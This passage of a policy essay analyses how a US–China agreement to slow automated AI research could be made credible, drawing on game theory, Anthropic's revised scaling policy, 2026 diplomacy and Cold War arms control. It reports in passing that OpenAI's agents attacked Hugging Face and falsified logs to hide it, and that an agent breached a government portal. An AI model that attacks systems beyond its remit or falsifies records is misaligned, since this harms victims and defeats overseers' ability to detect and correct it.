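With invented values of *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, a state complies if *w* is at least 4/8, or 0.5. If the milestone raises *T* to 30 and changes nothing else, *w* must be at least 24/28, or about 0.86.

A weight of 0.86 a quarter means that a benefit a year away counts for about 54 per cent as much as the same benefit now, and most governments are probably at least that patient. But *w* also falls with the chance that cooperation will end for some other reason, such as a new president, a war, or a third country joining the race. If that chance is 10 per cent a quarter, *w* cannot exceed 0.9, which is only slightly above the required 0.86.

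Poor detection removes the margin by raising the minimum *w* needed for compliance. If the other state notices cheating with probability *s* each quarter, the condition becomes *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *s*(*R* − *P*)).

| Chance of detection each quarter | Weight needed before the milestone (*T* = 10) | Weight needed after it (*T* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
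| 25% | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A state with a weight of 0.9 would comply before the milestone even if its rival detected cheating only a quarter of the time, but after the milestone it would cheat even if its rival detected cheating half the time. The same inspections that had seemed adequate for years could therefore become inadequate within months.

Fearon models detection as a delay instead of a probability. In his model, the threat of detection deters cheating only if the weight over the whole delay is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). For a state with a weight of 0.9 per quarter, the delay can be at most about 20 months when *T* is 10 and a little over 4 months when *T* is 30. Honest monthly reports would be quick enough, but a government could easily hide a cluster of chips for longer than four months.

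Mistaken accusations also weaken compliance. If A has a 5 per cent chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that B has cheated, and responds by racing permanently, the effective weight falls from 0.9 to just under 0.86, which is slightly too low to sustain compliance. With a milder response, such as racing for two quarters and then trying again, the agreement would survive mistakes better but deter cheating less.

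Uneven terms also weaken the promise. Suppose A gets 8 a quarter from mutual restraint and B gets 4. After the milestone, A needs a weight of 0.79 and B needs 0.93, so at 0.9 B would cheat but A would not. Fearon finds the same pattern in his model, where two equally powerful states can enforce a symmetrical deal most easily. He adds that a less powerful state will accept worse terms, since it suffers more without a deal. The risk that B will cheat gives A a reason not to press its advantage too hard when drafting the slowdown.

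### A prize that ends the game

The calculation assumes that B can always punish A later, but some people expect automated research to give the winner a lead too large for anyone to do so. Suppose cheating gives A some chance of a permanent advantage worth 30 in every later quarter. If that chance is more than one in seven, A does better by cheating, however patient it is. An inspection system can fix this only if it catches A before the advantage becomes permanent.

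The size of the prize therefore matters a great deal, and Fearon has argued that people overstate it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that matches people across most tasks, he doubts that such AI would let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block every missile. Nobody could test such a complex operation, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements or disconnect its systems. If he is right, even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and B would keep some means of punishing A. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so an imaginary prize could still tempt A to cheat or frighten B into attacking first.

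Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why B might attack. When power is about to shift quickly, the rising state would like to prevent an attack by promising its rival generous treatment later, but once it is strong it can do better by breaking that promise. The rival foresees this and may fight before the shift happens. In Powell's simplest case, patient states fight if the shift in the probability of victory is larger than *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of the disputed benefits that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy 20 per cent, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

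For AI, the fight might consist of sabotaging data centres. To prevent this, A could offer B a share of the benefits of advanced AI, but B would have little reason to believe the offer. A slowdown might be more convincing because it would keep the shift in power small. A common ceiling would let B catch up, but A would then have to trust B not to exceed it once they were level. If both halved their pace instead, the balance of capability would change much less, and each would have less reason to fear the other's future intentions.

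### Six ways to strengthen the promise

Installing verification before the duties take effect probably helps most. In the table, raising the chance of detection from 25 per cent to certainty lowers the weight that a state needs after the milestone from 0.96 to 0.86, enough to change the decision of a state at 0.9. Early installation also means that a government that wants to cheat at a declared site must first remove the cameras or turn inspectors away, which its rival would notice the same day. Secret sites remain a problem, and verification does not reduce what a state could gain by cheating.

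Automatic duties remove the easiest way to avoid complying, which is to delay a vote. If the slowdown starts without a further decision, a government that does not want it has to break the agreement openly. This makes refusal politically harder but does not force anyone to obey. IEA members left their automatic oil-sharing rules unused, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions on Iran that the snapback restored. A more forceful version would use chips that stop working unless both states renew their licences. Engineers would have to secure these chips against the governments that own them, which is much harder than protecting them from ordinary thieves.

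A and B could also slow down in small reciprocal steps. If they use four equal steps, cheating during the first brings roughly a quarter of the extra gain, 6 instead of 24, and still puts all the later benefits at risk. The weight needed falls to about 0.6. Each step also gives each state some evidence about the other's intentions. But once both have slowed down fully, the extra gain from cheating is 24 again, so steps are a good way to start a slowdown but don't help much to sustain it.

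Small steps also work badly if power changes in jumps. Powell examines a model in which two states bargain over land that affects who would win a war. They never fight if each small concession changes the odds only slightly, but if one strip of land contains a mountain pass, giving it up can change the odds so much that the owner prefers to fight. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys 20 per cent of the benefits, war is certain only if the odds jump by at least 25 points. AI research might contain a similar jump, perhaps at the point where AI no longer needs people to choose the experiments, and a series of small steps would not get the two states safely past it.

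Each state could give a third party valuable collateral that it would lose if it cheated, which would make cheating less tempting. In the example, a state that was certain to forfeit a deposit worth 20 would gain only 10 by cheating, which brings the weight it needs back down to 0.5. A deposit of 24 would remove the temptation. But the deposit has to be almost as large as the prize, and rivals would have to agree on who holds it and who decides when to seize it. China has probably become more reluctant to leave assets within reach of other governments since Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022. A more modest version might be easier to arrange. Both states' developers rent computing power in third countries, and those countries could agree in advance to cut off whichever side broke the agreement.

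If the slowdown were written into domestic law, a government that wanted to cheat would need help from other people at home. If the US Congress required large developers to slow down once the panel reported, a president who wanted to race would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or openly defy the courts, and either would warn B. The protection is limited because one Congress cannot bind the next. It is also uneven, since China's leaders can change course without a public vote, so a Chinese law would reassure A less than an American one would reassure B. Powell also describes how leaders may choose a fight that leaves their country worse off if winning would improve their own chances of staying in power. A president facing an election might break a slowdown for the same reason.

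Limits on withdrawal address a different problem from cheating. A state that leaves openly does not get the payoff of 30, because its rival starts to race at the same time. It will want to leave only if it now prefers an open race to mutual restraint, for example because it thinks it will win. A long notice period gives the other side time to prepare, but only if the departing state respects it. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that one more day of notice was enough. If leaving is too hard, a government may stay in and cheat, which is worse for its rival than an open departure.

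### Planning for changed circumstances

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos finds that states deliberately build flexibility into many treaties to deal with changed circumstances. When states are unsure how an agreement's benefits will be distributed, they often give it a limited term and plan to renegotiate, so that a party with a bad deal can wait for the next round instead of withdrawing. Her best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, did not want to renounce them permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect them. The 1968 text therefore set an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

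A and B could similarly agree to a six-month slowdown, renewable after a review. This would make the promise smaller and might speed up the original negotiations, since Fearon finds that states hold out less over a deal that will matter only briefly. The review should not fall on the day the trigger fires. Fearon describes cases in which a state threatens to abandon existing cooperation unless it gets better terms, and A would be well placed to do that just as its AI took over half of the research. It could avoid the slowdown for months without breaking any rule by insisting on changes that B could not accept.

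### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states deploy AI agents that loyally follow instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. If this worked and others could check it, a state could show in advance that its agents would comply with the treaty. The article mentions limits on uncontrollably rapid automated AI research as one possible provision of such treaties.

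The idea has an important gap for a research slowdown because it covers agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, while most automated AI research happens inside companies. Inspectors would also have to confirm that a developer was not running a second copy without the restriction, which brings back the problem of finding hidden chips. The agents would have to be reliable too, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither A nor B would be wise to depend on an agent's refusal yet. The approach might be more useful as an extra safeguard at declared sites, where an agent that refused to run a forbidden experiment could also alert the inspectors.

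### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations.

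Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
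- Government action on AI safety had been slow, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

A collective action problem underlies these reasons. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if a cautious developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision after joining Anthropic, writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of its models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years,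 or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. He did not think the company should do either while others carried on. He also felt that the old policy was distorting the company's risk assessments.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have been very costly. They worry that without the pledge the company is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that by its own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

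Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the revision the longer they studied it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, including risk from some internal models. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment that nobody would follow.

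Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for the model's safety, but only while it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case. It has since revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, AI has not crossed the threshold if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

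Anthropic's revision of its pledge is weak evidence about how states would behave. Anthropic made the promise alone, so no partner had promised anything in return or could retaliate when it changed its mind. Its board can approve a new version at any time, while a treaty party needs the others' consent to change the terms. Anthropic also rewrote the pledge before it had to carry it out, so nobody learned what it would have done at the threshold. Its main argument, that it could not stop while others carried on, would even support a treaty that bound every developer. The way the promise weakened does seem likely to carry over to states. If they found a slowdown unattractive as the milestone approached, they might also prefer to rewrite the definition rather than break the agreement, and honest uncertainty about the evidence would give them good arguments for doing so.

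### Fear as a reason to comply

The milestone makes cheating more attractive, but it could also make states more afraid of racing. Suppose that once AI leads half of the research, both governments believe that each quarter of racing, whether one state races or both do, brings each of them an average loss of 10, equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Cheating is then worth 20 instead of 30, and a mutual race is worth −8 instead of 2. The weight a state needs falls from 0.86 to 0.5, its value before the milestone raised the prize. If the feared loss is 24 or more, a state gains nothing by cheating even in the first quarter.

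Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The crisis made both governments more cooperative than most people would have predicted a year earlier. But both kept testing underground and building missiles, so the agreements did little to slow the arms race.

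Sarah Kreps makes the related argument in the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how capable the other side's AI is, and that clearer progress could give rivals a shared understanding of the risks. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expects competition to make states and companies cut corners. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that a milestone would be clear enough to frighten anyone. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after the company tightened its safeguards against biological weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

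Compliance depends heavily on whether governments fear AI itself, which makes racing less attractive, or a rival's AI, which makes being first more valuable. If the milestone brings a feared loss of 10 but also doubles the prize to 60, the weight needed rises from 0.5 to 0.76. In the invented agreement, experts from both states spend the weeks before the slowdown testing the most capable research systems together. If they watch a model deceive its developers, both governments may want the slowdown more than they did when they signed. If the model instead behaves perfectly and does a year's research in a month, B will see how much it stands to lose, and A will see how much it would give up by slowing down.

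## Whether political statements lead to binding agreements

No government has promised to slow AI development when a milestone is reached, so there is no evidence on whether one would keep such a promise. Since 2023 governments have issued non-binding statements about AI, which supporters see as a step toward firmer obligations. The record on AI is short and mostly discouraging. The best historical example of non-binding statements leading to firmer obligations began in Helsinki in 1975, and it took eleven years to produce compulsory inspections.

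### The summit texts of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. The declaration set no threshold and did not refer to AI that improves itself. Its main practical results were further summits and an international scientific report on AI risks.

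Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further at Seoul in May 2024, promising to work to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Their examples of severe risk included a model that could escape human oversight through "autonomous replication and adaptation". That is related to AI research automation, but a model can copy itself to avoid being switched off without doing any research. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris summit's statement, issued in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

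Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a stronger promise at Seoul. They said they would publish thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a trigger with a severe consequence, but each company sets its own threshold and can change it later, as Anthropic has done. About a dozen companies had published safety policies by early 2025.

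The Seoul promises did at least give outsiders something to cite. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody could take the company to court, but it had to answer a more specific complaint than carelessness.

The clearest statement of the period came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule applies however advanced AI is, so it needs no threshold and has no bearing on self-improvement. It probably required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted to hand over the decision. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation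 had followed.

### The scientists' red line on self-improvement

The most relevant text is a statement signed at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, could not bind any state. The statement set five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The scientists applied this to building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as to making copies. The other four red lines concerned power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception.

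If used to trigger a slowdown, this red line would probably take effect late. Anthropic's AI led 26 per cent of the company's research in August 2026, but people supervised and approved the work, so the company could say it was well within the line. It could say the same at 90 per cent if employees still approved each project, even without understanding it. The words "should be able to" make the line stricter, because a developer would cross it by building a system that could improve itself alone, whether or not anyone let it. Testers would then have to show that a system lacked this ability, which is much harder than checking that a person approved the work.

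At later meetings, the scientists discussed how governments might enforce such limits. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed an international body that could make sure states adopted basic preparations, including model registration and "tripwires". In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could verify and a technically competent body to coordinate them. Over the same period, the governments' statements moved away from thresholds.

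Scientists can agree on red lines much more easily than governments can, because they give up no chips, secrets or military advantage by signing. Their statements may still influence governments. Xue Lan, for example, who signed in Beijing, has chaired a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance. But neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the red line on self-improvement.

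### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as criminals.

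On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought such a mechanism could set a precedent for other countries (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The AI talks were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That may have made them easier to arrange, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt them.

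Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet's three sentences on the subject. According to these, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, the next exchange "will occur by November 2026", and the countries agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The three sentences do not define an incident, set a threshold or mention AI that improves itself.

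China's one-page statement also gave little detail, but it confirmed both the channel and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News. According to the statement, the two sides would also sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces. They did not announce a similar document for AI.

Neither leader presented any of this as a step towards limits. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

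The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. His remarks leave room for stronger duties later but do not promise any.

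### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 12 November, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. A week later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, and both mentioned AI in their accounts of the meeting. The exchange happened on time if a conversation between the leaders counts, but the September texts may have meant a separate session between officials, which neither government appears to have announced.

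The same September summit made more specific arrangements for trade than for AI. It put a Board of Trade into operation to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, but set only a month for the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural working group would meet soon.

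The two sides also described the results of the Shenzhen meeting differently. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the call for coordination on AI risks to Xi alone and does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. It says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. China's foreign ministry gave no timetable for the plan.

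The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). When he announced the joint guardrails the next day, he gave no details beyond saying that super intelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ.

Bessent's claim that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions has a similar weakness. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks contained it. Bessent said it applied to any major military operation, which is far broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 wording, while only the American side has described this agreement, so China could later say it had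 accepted something narrower.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. No decision on AI appears to be scheduled, but the meeting will still be an early test of whether the governments publish a text on the guardrails or set a starting date for the incident channel.

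### The incident channel as a first triggered duty

The incident channel is the closest the two countries have come to a triggered agreement. If it works, an AI incident will lead one government to do something for the other that it would not otherwise have done. So far they have agreed to build the channel but have not promised to use it. Newsroom America's summary of Bessent's speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), describes the channel as allowing either nation to promptly alert the other, not as requiring it to.

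The two governments would also need to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo's test was unauthorised access by an AI agent in either country, and Kyle Chan's was serious physical or economic harm. Officials have spoken more broadly of "serious incidents" involving a country's own models and of incidents that could affect national security. The table shows how these four tests apply to two real cases from 2026 and two invented ones. In the first real case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company based in New York, in July. In the second, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

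| Test | Attack on Hugging Face | Breach of the Australian portal | An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | AI comes to lead half of a developer's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Serious incident involving a country's own models | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
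| Incident that could affect national security | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Only if a milestone counts as an incident |

The hospital is the easy case, and also the one in which China would already know something was wrong. Triolo's test is clearer than the others but gives odd results. It would require Washington to tell Beijing about an attack by one American company's agents on another American company, but not about the breach in Australia. Trump, who has objected to opening up American AI, might well accept not reporting the breach but refuse to report the attack. A rule based on whose model caused the incident would cover both cases, though it would still need a definition of "serious".

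Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into two categories. The first is accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and the second is deliberate attacks with AI. A government will rarely announce its own deliberate attack, so the channel would mostly carry news of accidents and of attacks by criminals. The first category is more relevant to research automation, because a model that began improving itself without permission would be behaving unexpectedly during research. The channel could therefore cover such a case even if the model had harmed nobody, but it would not cover a planned rise in automation.

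The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments, as Triolo noted, and American rules on this are patchy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the reports go to a state emergency office. Congress has not passed the federal reporting bill introduced in June. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules were written for hacking and equipment failures and may not cover a laboratory model that misbehaves without disrupting a network.

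Fast reporting rules help only if the company knows what has happened. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even under a one-hour deadline, OpenAI would have given no notice for nine days. If the target had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have spent those days investigating an attack from American computers, without being told by the US government that it might have been an accident. The two governments could reduce this danger by letting the victim's government use the channel without waiting for a notice, to ask whether the other country's developers were running tests. The other government would then have to question its companies and reply within a fixed time.

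A duty to answer such questions would still require much less of a government than a duty to slow down. An incident notice reports something that has already gone wrong, and the sender only has to send a message. A slowdown would start when AI was working well, would require the government to give orders to private companies, and might last for years. The channel also doesn't need verification in the way a slowdown would, because the victim of an attack has its own evidence.

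There are possible steps in between. A notice could oblige both sides to hold a technical meeting within, say, two weeks. Several similar incidents within a year could lead to joint tests of the kind of model involved. If those tests showed that developers were losing control of automated research, the two governments would have shared evidence for a slowdown. Neither has announced plans for any of this, and each step would need separate consent. But officials who had handled a few notices together would at least have agreed on some facts before any message about the milestone.

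### How Helsinki led to inspections

The Helsinki Final Act is the standard example of a political statement that led to stronger commitments. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all the countries of Europe signed it in August 1975, and they deliberately did not make it a treaty. Much of it sets out broad principles on borders, trade and human rights, but it also includes a request that states announce large military exercises in advance, so that neighbours would not mistake them for preparations to invade.

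This measure was itself a small triggered duty, because a state planning an exercise with more than 25,000 troops was to give at least 21 days' notice. However, the text described the measure as voluntary, did not provide for inspections, and made inviting foreign observers optional. The Soviet Union gave notice of its huge exercise Zapad-81 in 1981 but left out some of the details the text called for, including the number of troops. The United States complained that this violated the Final Act, but it could not send inspectors to check.

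Negotiators in Stockholm strengthened the rules between 1984 and 1986. Later agreements lowered the threshold again and added limits on weapons.

| Text | What set off the duty | Notice | Inspections | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | None | Political |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Each state had to accept up to three a year | Political |
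| Vienna Document, 1992 | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | As in Stockholm, with visits to check military data | Political |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | None; limits on weapons applied | – | Extensive | Legally binding |

American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, the first such inspection under the Stockholm rules. Three years later, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe and led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons.

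The Stockholm Document shows that a text can be demanding without being legally binding. States could not refuse an inspection on the ground that their promise was only political, and in practice they let the inspectors in. For AI, whether Trump and Xi sign a treaty may therefore matter less than whether they write down a number, a deadline and a right to check. A political text could also avoid a vote in the US Senate, though a later president could drop it more easily than a treaty. States can still leave treaties, as Russia did when it withdrew from the conventional forces treaty in 2023.

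The threshold for announcing military exercises fell by almost two-thirds in 17 years, while the definition of a "heavy" missile was raised to accommodate missiles the Soviet Union had built. This is probably because announcing a smaller exercise requires little more than extra paperwork, while a tighter definition of a missile can deprive a state of the weapon. An AI notification rule could therefore start with only the most serious incidents and cover smaller ones as both sides got used to it. Negotiators should not expect a threshold for slowing down to become stricter in the same way.

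It is debatable how much credit the Final Act deserves. The review meeting in Belgrade that ended in 1978 achieved almost nothing, and the breakthrough came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In August 1986 his chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm to say that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its soil. Without Gorbachev, the talks might have gone on for years. But he would have needed more time to reach an agreement without the Helsinki process, which had already produced a negotiating forum, a decade of arguments about what counted as a large exercise, and a text to improve.

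The Final Act also had advantages that the US–China dialogue lacks. It scheduled follow-up meetings, so failure in Belgrade led to another attempt in Madrid. Armies held exercises every year, which gave states regular practice, and satellites could observe most of the armies' activity. The wider bargain also gave each side something it wanted, with the Soviet Union getting acceptance of Europe's post-war borders and Western countries getting commitments on human rights. Easier access to chips would be the obvious thing to offer China in the AI talks, but according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an American rule further restricting that access took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

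The biggest difference from the Helsinki process is speed. That process took eleven years to produce compulsory inspections and fifteen to produce a treaty that limited weapons, whereas AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from about 1 to 26 per cent in roughly half a year. Negotiators would need to move much faster, and might need a shock like the Chernobyl accident, after which governments adopted a notification treaty in five months.

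### Statements that led nowhere

The United States and China made a similar agreement in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal commercial secrets. They set up a hotline and a regular dialogue between ministers, much like the arrangements of 2026. The security company FireEye later reported far fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and the dialogue had lapsed. The two governments never turned the understanding into a treaty.

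This precedent is somewhat encouraging, since the statement may have reduced hacking for a while. It was also more specific than anything the two governments have said about AI. But it included no agreed way to decide whether a particular theft had violated it, so the two governments could not resolve a US accusation that China denied. An AI incident channel without a common definition of an incident would have the same problem.

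Hotlines can also fail when both sides need them. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The line was working, but China declined the call to show displeasure, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. A rule that officials must answer an AI notice within a few hours, whatever the political situation, would make it harder to refuse contact as a protest.

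In 1985 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty abolishing their ground-launched medium-range missiles. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council affirmed the same words in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin used them again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The statement is clearly a poor guide to what will follow. In 1985 the US and Soviet governments were already negotiating over particular missiles, and no such negotiation on the pace of AI is known to exist.

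### Whether statements relieve the pressure to act

Some critics think statements, like triggered agreements, can give leaders an excuse to do nothing more. A government that benefits from delay can also keep the talks going without ever finishing them. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of Asia-Pacific studies in Taiwan, thinks China did this in its three summits with Trump in 2026. He described Xi's goal as "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about the relationship as a whole, but either country could use AI talks to gain time, China to catch up and the United States to extend its lead.

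Vague wording can also make a later agreement harder to reach. The American and Chinese governments both now say that humans should control AI. An American official may mean that a person approves military strikes, while a Chinese official may also mean that the state controls what AI tells its citizens. Each government can defend its reading as the one it agreed to, so negotiators may have to reopen a point that seemed settled before they can write a rule.

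The pressure does not seem to have gone away after Shenzhen, at least in the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, saying it could not wait until 2027. A promise of guardrails was unlikely to satisfy her, so a better test would be whether less committed politicians lose interest, and it is too early to tell.

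Statements can be worth signing even if most of them fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have a 10 per cent chance of reaching a binding agreement in time if they sign no statement. A statement that leads to serious follow-up raises the chance to 25 per cent, and one that only relieves pressure lowers it to 5 per cent. Signing then helps if the chance of serious follow-up is above one in four. Someone who thinks a major accident would otherwise force governments to act might put the starting chance at 20 per cent, and the chance of serious follow-up would then have to be above three in four.

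Whether governments follow up on a political statement depends partly on how they write it. The ministers at Seoul set a date for their thresholds but did not assign an institution to produce them, and nothing happened when they missed it. The Final Act committed its signatories to meet again and review what each had done. If Trump and Xi publish their guardrails in Miami, including a date for the first test of the incident channel would be a better sign that they are serious than another statement about human control.
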